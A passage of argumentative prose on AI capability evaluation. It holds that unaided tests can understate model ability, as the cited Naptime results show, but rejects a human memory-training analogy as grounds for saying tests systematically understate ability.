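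The conclusion is still true, because experiments on models establish it directly. GPT-4 Turbo's results with Naptime prove that an unaided test can understate ability, without any evidence from human memory. The memory research adds ideas for experiments. For example, an evaluator could copy the Berlin researchers by training models on a task, making it steadily harder, and recording where each model starts to fail.

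Getting from "can" to "systematically" would take two more premises:

6. Most people gain a lot from such methods on most memory tasks.
7. Models resemble people in whatever determines how often the gains occur and how large they are.

The human evidence contradicts the sixth claim. Short lessons helped little, the method of loci sometimes made recall worse, and the few people who made large gains had trained for a long time, usually on one kind of material.

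The seventh premise fails for a more basic reason. How often people improve depends on their motivation, their age, how long they practise and how fast the test goes, whereas how often models improve depends on what the original test left out, how well the model can use the missing aid, and whether its developers have already trained it to work that way. Even if everyone could double their digit span, that would not show that most AI tests understate ability by any particular amount.
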